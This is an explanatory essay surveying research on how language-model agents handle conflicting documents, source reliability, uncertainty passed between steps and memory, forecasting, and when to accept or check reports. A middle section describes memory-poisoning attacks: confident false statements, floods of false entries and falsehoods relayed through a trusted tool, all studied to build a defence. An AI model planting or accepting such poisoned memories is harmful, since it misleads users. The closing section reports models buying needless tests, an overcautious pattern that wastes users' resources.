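A model often has its own answer before it reads a document. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses and sports records, first without a document and then with one. They altered the answer in many of the documents, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and their own answer was wrong, both models followed the document about 90% of the time.

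The models were less likely to follow a document the further its answer was from their own. In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, while the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg and rejected one that gave 300 mg. This resembles the gate around a Kalman filter's prediction, which has the same weakness of letting moderate errors through. The models were also less likely to follow a document when they had given their original answer a high probability.

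Following the document can be right even for a model that knows a lot. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly on its own. Suppose that documents are right 95% of the time and that their errors are independent of the model's. The document is then right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.53 = 50% of cases, and the reverse is true in only 0.05 × 0.47 = 2%. An agent that always followed the document would do well with those documents but badly on ClashEval, which deliberately made errors common. A high adoption rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the documents are wrong.

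Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to its answers with and without the document, and kept the answer with the higher probability. Models gave very high probabilities to almost any answer they had read in a document, so the researchers switched to comparing percentile ranks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30% of all scored cases to 11%, but errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2% to 9%.

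### Official, popular and repeated sources

Two documents may also contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the profession of an invented person. The models had no prior information about the answer, so the researchers could measure how much the name of a source changed the probability that a model chose its table. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

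Repetition reversed this order. When the prompt contained the same table twice, both times from one social media user, the balance shifted by about 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 models then preferred that table to the government's. When the prompt attributed a single copy of the table to two different users, the shift was only about 6 points. A second independent source should count for more than a repetition, as with the web pages about the compressor, where a second page added support only if it was independent of the first.

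Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. All these models answered without reasoning first, and the trained model was tested only on tables of the same simple kind. Zhu's research agents hardly responded to extra copies of a false conclusion, but a single document had often been enough for them to accept it.

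A preference for official sources is a crude guide, because newspapers differ greatly in quality. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell good news sites from bad ones. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, for a number, told them that a news site had given a different number, and asked again. The 132 sites were real and had published reliability ratings, and the researchers varied reliability and popularity separately.

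The size of a model's change correlated only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When two sites made the same claim, models moved further for the more reliable one about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 was no better at this, although it kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them. Larger and newer models were better at judging claims but no better at judging sources.

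Some of this indifference may be sensible, because a news site's general reliability may be a poor guide to whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola in 1984. But that doesn't explain why popularity should count for more than reliability, even if both effects were small.

The models had some information about which sites were reliable, and they used part of it when prompted. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before updating, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, and their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The correlation between their updates and the published ratings also rose, but only to 0.09.

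Together, these results suggest that models respond much more to a source's name or style than to its track record. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models confused reliable and unreliable sources more often when judging real news articles than when judging artificial texts. It suggests that the artificial texts were easier because their styles differed more, like those of a newspaper article and an anonymous forum post. Models that reason before answering did better on both kinds of text.

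### Filtering documents or weighting them

Developers can judge the sources before the model reads them, then either drop some documents or keep them all and give them different weights. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tested several filters on a test set built around sources of different authority. A language model scored each document, and only the best one, three or five went to the model that wrote the answer. Every filter improved accuracy compared with no filtering, and those that used the source's authority improved it most.

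Some methods weight documents by source but use the weights only to choose which documents enter the prompt. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a weight for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for text written by AI. A blog post with a relevance of 0.90 therefore scores 0.45 and ranks below a peer-reviewed paper with a relevance of 0.50, which scores 0.475. But if the blog post does enter the prompt, nothing in this calculation makes the model trust it less than the peer-reviewed paper. *Source-Aware Reranking* describes its weights as assumptions rather than values learned from data.

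*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a soft and a hard version of such a score. The soft version adds a multiple of the source's credibility to the document's relevance. The hard version first sets the credibility to 1 if it reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise, so it cuts off as abruptly as a sensor gate.

To use the weights until the end, a program has to apply them when it combines answers as well as when it chooses documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) suggests adding up the weights of the documents that support each keyword and accepting those whose total passes a threshold. This is better than counting documents, but the choice of weights matters. If AI-written pages each had a weight of 0.30, four of them would outweigh one peer-reviewed paper at 0.95, even if the pages were worthless as evidence. An agent that added the logarithms of likelihood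 ratios would avoid this, because a worthless page has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0.

Suppose the cold store agent has a credence of 0.10 that its compressor is defective, and it finds five weak pages that report the defect, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 drops all five and leaves the credence at 0.10. Weighting them as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and raises the credence to 0.46. If four of the pages are copies of the first, the correct credence is 0.14, so the filter's result is closer than the weighted one.

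Leaving the weighting to the language model has had mixed results. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to combine their prior with the new claim in proportion to the source's reliability, the models distinguished better between sources, but they also changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones. Until models can do this dependably, a filter is safer when good documents remain after it removes the bad ones. Zhang's gate often left the agent with no documents, which hurt the performance of the model with the least knowledge.

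## Keeping track of uncertainty across steps and memory

After an agent has filtered or weighted its documents, it draws a conclusion and bases its next step on it. Suppose it draws five conclusions in a row, each with a probability of 0.90 if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is 0.90⁵, or 0.59. With ten such conclusions, it would be 0.35. An agent that records each conclusion as fact proceeds as if the probability were 1. It might miss the problem even if it checked every step, because each conclusion is likely given the earlier ones.

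The fifth conclusion can be true even if an earlier one is false, so its probability is at least 0.59. Less certain steps lead to larger errors. In the cold store, one agent might listen for alarms, another manage the stock, and a third order replacements. When the alarm sounds, the first agent should have a credence of 4/13 in failure, but it reports "the freezer has failed". The stock agent then calculates a 0.70 probability of spoilage and reports "the stock has spoiled". The purchasing agent treats spoilage as certain, although the correct credence is 0.25.

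### Where the doubt gets lost

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the name "confidence laundering" for this process. A shaky decision takes on a tidy form, such as a search query or a fluent sentence, and the next component trusts it too much. They describe four places where an agent that answers questions by searching the web can lose its doubts:

- It turns the question into a search query, which doesn't show what other queries it nearly chose.
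- It condenses the search results into a summary and leaves out the gaps.
- It selects some of the evidence and drops its reasons for hesitating over the rest.
- It gives a final answer, which may hide doubts from all the earlier steps.

An agent might give three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it picks the most probable query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases. A later component that receives only the query can't distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. If it also receives the user's question, it may detect the ambiguity, but only by repeating work the agent already did.

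In another of their invented examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, and some give Zimmer's birthplace. The agent may be unsure which composer the user means and whether it has read enough to answer. It then writes a summary stating that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Nothing in the summary indicates that there was a second composer, so a component that sees only the summary would naturally answer "Germany".

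If the agent attached a confidence score of 0.60 to the summary, the score would show that the summary was uncertain, but not why. In this case, the next component should look up Howard or ask the user which composer she means. If the score were low because the search had found only poor pages, it should search again. Shi and colleagues argue that a single score can't separate these cases, and that scores are hard to combine when the doubts come from different steps. They think a description in words is better but still leaves out too much. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

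To test this, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times using web search. If the answers differed widely in meaning, they labelled the question uncertain. A classifier then predicted the label from what a later component would receive. The table shows the probability that the classifier ranked a random uncertain question above a random certain one. Guessing would give 0.50.

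| What the agent passes on | Probability of correct ranking | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and a score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and internal state | 0.87 | 89% |

These results don't show that one number is too little. The label comes from one number, the spread of the 20 answers, so a score equal to that spread would have predicted it perfectly. The score tested was a poor one. The right-hand column is also less impressive than it looks, because 79% of the questions were uncertain by the paper's stricter definition. If the classifier faced the same mix, it could have matched the third row by calling every question uncertain. The test also doesn't show whether a later component would choose the right remedy, which is the main point of the argument against single scores.

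### Passing several answers forward

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, put the proposal into practice. At each handoff, the agent passes on a list of possible answers with a probability for each. It also passes on 64 numbers per answer that summarize the model's internal state when it considered that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

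new probability ∝ ((1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence) × e^ρ

Here α is between 0 and 1, and ρ is an adjustment that the network computes for each answer. When α is 0, the network multiplies each inherited probability by the factor e^ρ, as virtual evidence does. When α is 1, it discards the inherited probabilities, much as an input to Jeffrey's rule replaces an old credence. LProp sets α to 0 for yes/no questions and has the network compute it for questions with more than two possible answers. The network learns e^ρ from questions with known answers, whereas a likelihood ratio comes from measured error rates.

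In one recorded run on a statistics question, the first draft gave answer D a probability of 0.92 and answer B only 0.05. Given these figures and a separate derivation of the answer, the next component raised B to 0.77 and lowered D to 0.22. After a check of that derivation, B rose to 0.87, and B was correct. The derivation multiplied the network's odds of B over D by about 63, and the check multiplied them by about 2. If the first component had passed on only "D", the second would have received no sign that B was a possibility. This run was picked afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

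The researchers tested LProp on four sets of questions with two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. One component read part of the evidence and the next read the rest. LProp gave better answers than four rival methods with both models on all four sets, though its advantage varied a lot. On mathematics questions, Mistral got 58.9% right with LProp and 46.8% with the best rival, while Qwen got 89.5% and 89.2%. LProp also processed 61% less text on average than a rival that writes its confidence and reasons into memory and reflects on them. But three of the four rivals were designed only to estimate risk, and the researchers had to add a step for revising answers.

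Comparing different handoffs is more informative. The table shows how many questions Qwen answered correctly before the new evidence arrived, and how many it answered correctly afterward with each of three kinds of handoff.

| Question set | Before new evidence | Probabilities only | Short text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (1,000 questions) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
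| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Probabilities alone helped much less than the other two handoffs. Part of this gap comes from the network's design, since a different network that also received no internal state from the first component answered 819 BoolQ questions correctly. But probabilities leave out how much evidence a belief is based on, which mattered in the coin experiments.

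LProp requires reading a model's internal state, but developers who can't do that can use a summary instead. The summary column shows that 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, brought most of the improvement on three of the four sets and half of it on HotpotQA. People can also read a summary, unlike the 64 numbers.

LProp can only recover an answer that was on the original list. HotpotQA has no fixed options, so the list consisted of four sampled answers and an "other" category. Probability could move to "other", but the agent still couldn't give the missing answer.

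### Memory that weighs each statement

An agent also hands information to itself when it stores a memory for later use. Many memory systems store statements as facts, and a simple way to handle contradictions is to keep the latest value. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested Nous, a system that instead stores a probability for each possible value. When a statement arrives with reliability *r*, Nous gives the stated value a likelihood of *r* and divides 1 − *r* equally among the other values, as in the benchmark for Guo's hints.

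Suppose the agent has no records for a new freezer and starts with a credence of 0.50 that it has failed. An engineer inspects it and reports that it has failed. Two colleagues who walked past then each write that it seems to be working. If the engineer's reliability is 0.95 and each colleague's is 0.60, the credence in failure ends at 0.89. If the agent gives all three a reliability of 0.80, it ends at 0.20, because the colleagues' two reports together outweigh the engineer's one. Keeping only the latest report would also give the wrong answer if the engineer is right.

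Singh found the same problem in a simulation with contradictory statements. With the same reliability for every entry, Nous identified the current value 67.1% of the time, worse than the 73.5% for keeping the latest value. With each entry's true reliability, it scored 100%, compared with 74.3% for keeping the latest value.

A memory system may not need to track uncertainty in ordinary conversations. In part of a standard test of conversational memory, a language model judged 72.5% of answers correct when the system kept the latest value and 69.6% when it used Bayesian updating. Singh explains that these conversations rarely contain conflicting statements of different reliability.

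A language model can supply the reliabilities Nous needs by estimating them from the wording of each statement, giving a high figure for "confirmed" and a low one for "I think". In a test with 60 short scenarios, confident statements received an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The table shows how often each method then found the current value.

| Scenarios | Reliability from wording | Latest value | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement |
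|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident statements are usually true | 100% | 67% | 46% | 90% |
| True value hedged, false value stated firmly | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

Singh wrote the scenarios so that confidence matched the truth in the first row but not in the second. The 100% therefore shows that the method works when wording is a reliable guide to the truth, but not how often people's wording is reliable.

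### Limits based on origin

Anyone who wants to plant a false memory can write confidently. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the language model rated their reliability at 0.96 on average. Nous can defend against this by setting a maximum reliability for each channel, such as web pages or a trusted tool. It uses the lower of that maximum and the rating based on wording, so if the maximum for web pages is 0.20, confident wording can't raise a web page's reliability above that.

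In a simulation, four trusted statements established a true value, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a limit of 0.20. The attack never succeeded against the system that applied this limit by origin, but it always succeeded against a system that kept the latest value and against another that judged reliability by wording. A system that used a majority count resisted three false statements but not ten.

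The formula explains why repeating false statements didn't help the attacker. When there are only two possible values, a statement with a reliability of 0.20 is four times as likely to be made if it is false as if it is true. Each of the 50 false statements therefore strengthened the agent's belief in the true value. As in the urn game, a statement with a reliability of 0.50 has no effect, which fits Singh's finding that the defence works for limits up to 0.50 and fails above about 0.55.

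This formula also helps explain why average accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a channel with a limit of 0.30. With two possible values, a true correction from that channel pushes the agent away from the truth. Most web pages are careless or out of date, but few are wrong more than half the time. A likelihood ratio slightly above 1 would describe such a page better, but then a flood of false statements could succeed. Fifty statements with a ratio of 1.25 each would multiply the odds by about 70,000, while four trusted statements with a ratio of 9 each would multiply them by 6,561. To prevent this, the agent would need to recognize that the 50 statements came from one author and count them as a single report.

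An attacker can also get around the limit by sending a false statement through a trusted tool. In the simulation, this attack succeeded every time if the agent recorded the tool as the origin, but success fell back to zero when the statement kept the limit of its original source. A real system would have to track each statement through every tool that handled it, which Singh describes as a requirement of the defence but has not built. Singh also set the limits by hand, without testing how reliable the channels were.

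### Forecasting agents that write down their beliefs

Agents that forecast events may run many searches before giving a probability, and some record their beliefs along the way. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the agent updates a record of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions as it searches. A language model writes the whole record, including the probability, and uses the open questions to choose what to search for next.

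In one run, the agent estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its estimate started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after it noted that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 0.65 when the agent learned of the US president's executive order and found that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches did not change the estimate. At the final step it fell to 0.28 because the agent concluded that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update. The name did not appear in time.

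No new search result caused that last drop. The agent had already seen signs that the maps were fixed images, but it had not yet listed them as counterevidence. A written record therefore preserves only the doubts the model has recognized. The agent could still correct itself because it also kept its full search history.

Murphy isolated the effect of the record by running the same agent with and without it on about 400 questions. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always answered 0.50 would score 50.

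| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

The two gains are too large to be due to chance alone, but the small loss for GPT-5.4 could be. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions from prediction markets. On those questions, the record also made the Gemini models' forecasts vary much less between repeated runs, but not GPT-5.4's. Murphy suggests that the record may have a stabilizing effect but doesn't claim to know why it helped.

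An agent that keeps a record of evidence can still count a repeated story twice, unless the language model detects the repetition when it sets the new probability. Murphy also tried an explicit Bayesian version, in which a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event happened and if it did not, on a scale from 0 to 10. The program turned each pair of ratings into a likelihood ratio, then tempered the ratios by raising them all to the same power to allow for overlapping results.

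The most accurate version worked best with a power of 0.35. With that power, three copies of a report with a ratio of 4 would multiply the odds by about 4.3, close to the correct 4, but three independent reports would also multiply them by about 4.3, when the correct figure is 64. Asking how typical a result is given the evidence already found would separate the two cases, and adding earlier evidence to the question did improve several versions. Even so, the best explicit version scored 65.7 on a sample of 80 questions, compared with 70.4 when the language model set the probability itself. Starting probabilities with no search results scored 63.1. The ratings were evidently so poor that combining them correctly could not make up for their errors.

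In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. One version kept a notebook of its current belief, unresolved questions and accumulated evidence, and updated it after each forecast. Another started afresh on each date. The notebook didn't help. The average squared error was 0.630 with it and 0.626 without it on one set of events, and 0.545 and 0.528 on another.

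The problem may have been the training, which rewarded each forecast separately and so gave the model no credit for notes that would help it later. The version without notes could also search again on each date and find the older articles, so it lost little by forgetting them. An agent can't do this with evidence that can't be searched for again, such as a noise it heard in the night.

The untrained model's error on the first set was 0.731. Most of the improvement from training seems to have come from better use of evidence. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. Replacing the untrained agent's articles with those the trained agent had found lowered a model's error by only 0.01 to 0.02.

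### What a record needs for a later retraction

All these records help an agent add evidence, but it may also need to remove evidence. If it learns that the alarm was stuck, it has to undo everything it concluded from the sound. The agents in the cold store could do this if they shared a record like this one.

| Entry | Content | Source | Reliability | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alarm sounded | Freezer alarm | Sounds with probability 0.80 if the freezer has failed, 0.20 if not | |
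| 2 | Credence in failure: 0.31 | Calculation | | Entry 1 and the prior of 0.10 |
| 3 | Credence in spoilage: 0.25 | Calculation | | Entry 2 and the spoilage rates |
| 4 | Replacement stock ordered | Purchasing agent | | Entry 3 |

The content of entry 1 is still true after the agent learns about the fault, so the entry should stay. The source column shows which entries the fault affects. The agent changes both probabilities in the reliability column to 1 and recalculates whatever depends on that entry. The credences in failure and spoilage return to their values before the alarm, and the purchasing agent reconsiders the order. Without the last column, the agent could correct its credence in failure and still leave the order in place.

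Nous keeps part of this information. For every change of belief, it stores the probabilities before and after, the time, and the text of the evidence. But restoring an earlier probability can also erase the effect of later evidence. Suppose a second, independent alarm with the same error rates raised the credence in failure from 0.31 to 0.64, and the agent then learned that the first alarm was stuck. Going back to the original 0.10 would discard the second alarm's evidence too. The agent should instead divide the current odds by the first alarm's ratio of 4, which leaves a credence of 0.31.

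Even this is wrong if both alarms share a faulty probe, because then neither should count. The source column must therefore record where a report originated as well as the device or tool that delivered it. If a monitoring system repeats a claim from a web page, the entry should name both, so that the agent can find the claim again if the page turns out to be wrong.

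## When to treat an uncertain report as settled

An agent that considered all its doubts at every step would get little done. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) illustrates the problem with Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. One train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop at his station, in which case he pays a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50. Renzo ignores the 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. Including it would double the number of cases and change the expected costs only to $3.0003 and $4.5002. Ten such doubts would turn his two cases into 2,048, too many to work through in the time he has.

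### How large the error can be

Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* describes someone who wants to know how likely rain is during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. Her credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the chances of rain in those cities are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.10. The exact answer is 0.772. If she ignores Los Angeles, she can just average the other two chances and get 0.80.

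We can show that this kind of error is always limited. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1 − ε in E and rounds it up to 1 by Jeffrey's rule. Its credence in any H moves from (1 − ε) × P(H | E) + ε × P(H | not E) to P(H | E), so

change in credence in H = ε × (P(H | E) − P(H | not E))

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so no credence changes by more than ε. In the tennis example, the change is 0.04 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.028.

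The better freezer alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if the freezer has failed and 0.001 otherwise. When it sounds, the agent's credence in failure is 0.991, and rounding that up to 1 raises its credence in spoilage only from 0.694 to 0.70. With the original alarm, ε is 9/13, and the same rounding raises the credence in spoilage from 0.25 to 0.70.

The limit applies only to the agent's credences at that moment, because later evidence can't lower a probability of 1. It is safer to round the probability for a single calculation and store the original figure.

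Rounding may also save less work than it seems to. After ruling out a possibility, the agent should rescale its other credences so that they still sum to 1, which Staffel calls pseudo-conditionalization. This uses the same arithmetic as conditionalization, and no known method does that quickly in every case. She concludes that people must use something simpler, even if their credences no longer quite fit together. For example, someone might have credences of 0.96 in A, 0.87 in B, and 0.86 in both. If she rounds A up to 1 and leaves the rest alone, B and "both A and B" still have different credences, although they should now be equal. Staffel thinks errors this small are usually acceptable if they make reasoning easier.

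*How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* replies that a different form of pseudo-conditionalization is practical to compute. This form relies on outright beliefs about which propositions influence which others. The cold store agent already has such a belief, since it takes for granted that the alarm is relevant to the stock only through the freezer.

### High stakes and long lists

A small error in a credence can lead to a very harmful decision. In one of Ross and Schroeder's cases, Hannah tells her friend Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. Sarah can reasonably offer it to a guest without allergies. But on the same evidence, she should give a nephew with a severe peanut allergy the tuna sandwich instead, because the one on the right might be peanut butter.

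Small chances of error also add up when an agent accepts many claims. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. An agent that accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.99 accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. But it also accepts that one ticket will win. The probability that at least one accepted claim is false can be as high as the sum of their individual error probabilities, which here is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

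The agent could avoid the contradiction by conditioning on each claim before considering the next. Each ticket it rules out makes the others more likely to win, so it would stop after ruling out 901 tickets. It would then be certain that the winner was among the last 99, although the initial probability of this was only 0.099. Starting at a different point would have left a different set of 99 tickets.

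In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes each of the 300 claims in her book, but also believes, from experience, that the book contains a mistake. Unlike the lottery paradox, it doesn't need a guaranteed winner. If each claim has an independent 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all 300 are true is about 0.05. An agent that has accepted 300 reports is in the same position.

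According to *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, an agent that believes every claim whose probability passes a fixed threshold below 1 may believe two claims without believing that both are true, and its beliefs may contradict each other.

### Theories of acceptance

Jeffrey doubted that we need outright belief once we have credences. Philosophers who disagree have to explain when an agent may treat an uncertain claim as true, and what happens to the agent's doubt when it does.

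Isaac Levi held that an agent's full beliefs determine what it regards as seriously possible. The agent gives these beliefs probability 1 and sees no risk that they are false, but it can still give them up later. It may adopt a full belief after weighing the risk of error against the value of the information, or it may have a standing policy of accepting what a certain source reports. Such a policy can produce contradictions. If the cold store agent has accepted "the freezer has failed" from the alarm and then accepts "it's fine" from a trusted technician, it has to withdraw at least one of them. Withdrawing a belief is better than becoming certain that the technician is careless. But until a contradiction appears, the agent has no reason to look for one, because it sees no chance that it is wrong. Levi could reply that nobody should fully believe in a failure at a credence of 0.31, though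 an agent with a careless standing policy would do so.

In its basic version, *The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) requires an agent's strongest belief to stay more probable than not when the agent learns anything consistent with it. The agent also believes everything that follows from this belief, so its beliefs can't contradict each other. When there are finitely many possibilities, each one that the belief allows must be more probable than all the excluded ones combined. If New York and Boston each have probability 0.48 and all other possibilities total 0.04, the belief "New York or Boston" meets this requirement.

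The result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If New York has twelve equally likely venues, each has a probability of 0.04, no higher than Los Angeles, and the agent can no longer hold the belief. In the lottery, the agent can't rule out any ticket if it considers all 1,000 separately, but it can rule out ticket 7 if it considers only whether that ticket wins. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way. The basic version is also lenient. After the freezer alarm, it allows the agent to believe that the freezer is working, because 0.69 is greater than 0.31. A threshold higher than one half would prevent this.

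Staffel objects that Leitgeb accepts that beliefs simplify reasoning but sets standards for them that he admits people can't meet. She argues that if beliefs exist to save effort, a correct rule for them can't demand more effort than they save.

Ross and Schroeder argue that believing something means treating it as true by default, and that a noticeable risk can override the default. Someone who is offered a penny to bet her life that steel is stronger than Styrofoam still believes that it is, but doesn't rely on that belief for the bet. They reject the view that a belief is just a credence high enough to act on, which implies that the offer would make her stop believing it.

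This account's weakness for a software agent is that the override works only if something draws attention to the risk. The agent can't calculate the expected loss from every default, because that would take the effort the default was meant to save. People seem to notice high stakes automatically, but an agent's builder has to supply a trigger, such as a rule that the agent must use its original credences for any action costing more than a set amount.

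Huang (2022) used simulations to compare several threshold rules for belief when agents must decide under time pressure. The results cast doubt on whether any threshold rule can be simple enough to save effort and still lead to good decisions. In *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) instead holds that credences should guide what an agent does, and that beliefs help it coordinate with others.

### Moving the stock, leaving it or checking

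When the costs are known, we can calculate how much it matters to treat an uncertain report as settled. Suppose moving the stock costs 1,000 and leaving it in a failed freezer costs 5,000. The agent can pay 100 for a perfect check before deciding, and then pays another 1,000 to move the stock only if the freezer has failed.

| Situation | Credence in failure | Expected cost of leaving | Cost of moving | Expected cost of checking first |
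|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm silent | 0.027 | 135 | 1,000 | 127 |
| No information from the alarm | 0.10 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Original alarm sounded | 0.31 | 1,538 | 1,000 | 408 |
| Better alarm sounded | 0.99 | 4,955 | 1,000 | 1,091 |
| Failure accepted as fact | 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Checking is the cheapest option if the agent's credence that the freezer has failed is between 0.025 and 0.90. Above 0.90, the agent should move the stock at once, so for this decision it loses nothing by treating the failure as fact. Below 0.025, it loses nothing by treating the freezer as working. The lower limit is closer to certainty than the upper one because a missed failure costs much more than an unnecessary move. If the alarm stays silent, the agent is 97.3% sure that the freezer is working, but it should still check because the remaining 2.7% chance of failure is above the lower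 limit.

If the original alarm sounds and the agent takes the failure as fact, it will never check, because it expects to spend 100 and learn nothing. It moves the stock at a cost of 1,000, when checking first would have cost 408 on average. The freezer is working on 9 of every 13 such nights, but the agent never finds this out because it doesn't check.

If no check is available, the agent should move the stock whenever its credence that the freezer has failed is above 0.20. At 0.31, it should act as if the freezer had failed, even though the freezer is probably working. Ross and Schroeder distinguish acting as if something is true from treating it as true in one's reasoning. The agent can move the stock and still take into account, when it plans the next day's deliveries, that the freezer is probably working.

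*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses a similar choice, in which an agent with a memory that may be false can act on it, abstain, or pay for a check that may itself be wrong. The paper proves that a check is worthless if neither result would change what the agent does. Suppose the freezer check is right only 90% of the time. After the original alarm, it is still worth buying, with a total expected cost of 600. After a silent alarm, it would be worthless, because even a result of "failed" would raise the credence in failure only to 0.20, where moving the stock is no cheaper than leaving it.

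### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides:

average over possible results of (best expected value given the result) ≥ best expected value without looking

A free check cannot raise the agent's expected cost, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking and will switch only if it expects to do better. The expected cost stays the same if one act is best under every result. In the cold store, a free perfect check would reduce the expected cost after an alarm from 1,000 to 308, so the agent should pay up to 692 for it.

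The theorem assumes that gathering the evidence has no downside, even from delay. In a game from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), language models can guess which bag holds a prize or take a turn to look inside one first, but the prize shrinks by a fixed factor each turn. If exactly one of two bags holds the prize, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, looking is worthwhile only if the prize keeps more than 60% of its value.

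The agent must also be able to tell which result it received, and must expect to condition on it and then choose the best act. Williamson's creature with two temperature detectors can't always tell which result it received, because it can't notice a missing message. Apart from informing the choice, looking must not affect the outcome, for example by letting warm air into the freezer.

Finally, the theorem uses the agent's own credences to calculate the expected value of checking. An agent that is certain of failure expects to gain nothing from a check, so refusing to check doesn't violate the theorem, and the agent's mistake came earlier, when it became certain.

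### Whether language-model agents check when they should

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The prompts gave the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action for each decision. They then scored how much worse each model's choices were, from 0 for the best action to 100 for the worst. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly worse immediate result but revealed something useful about the partner. The last column of the table shows how often the models made that choice.

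| Model | All three decisions optimal | Average excess cost | Chose the informative option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96 | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68 | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19 | 3 of 15 |

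Most of the models bought too many tests. In a group of 74 scenarios that began with a choice of whether to buy a test, the test was worth buying in 42 and not in the other 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini did in 26. Of the 108 needless tests that the seven models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free. In another scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it. Some models also skipped useful tests. Haiku skipped 8 of the 42, and Qwen skipped 5.

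Claude Sonnet 5 bought needless tests but ignored information available from ordinary work. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the audit whenever that was the best choice, but it always took the immediate saving when it could have learned about its partner by dividing the work differently.

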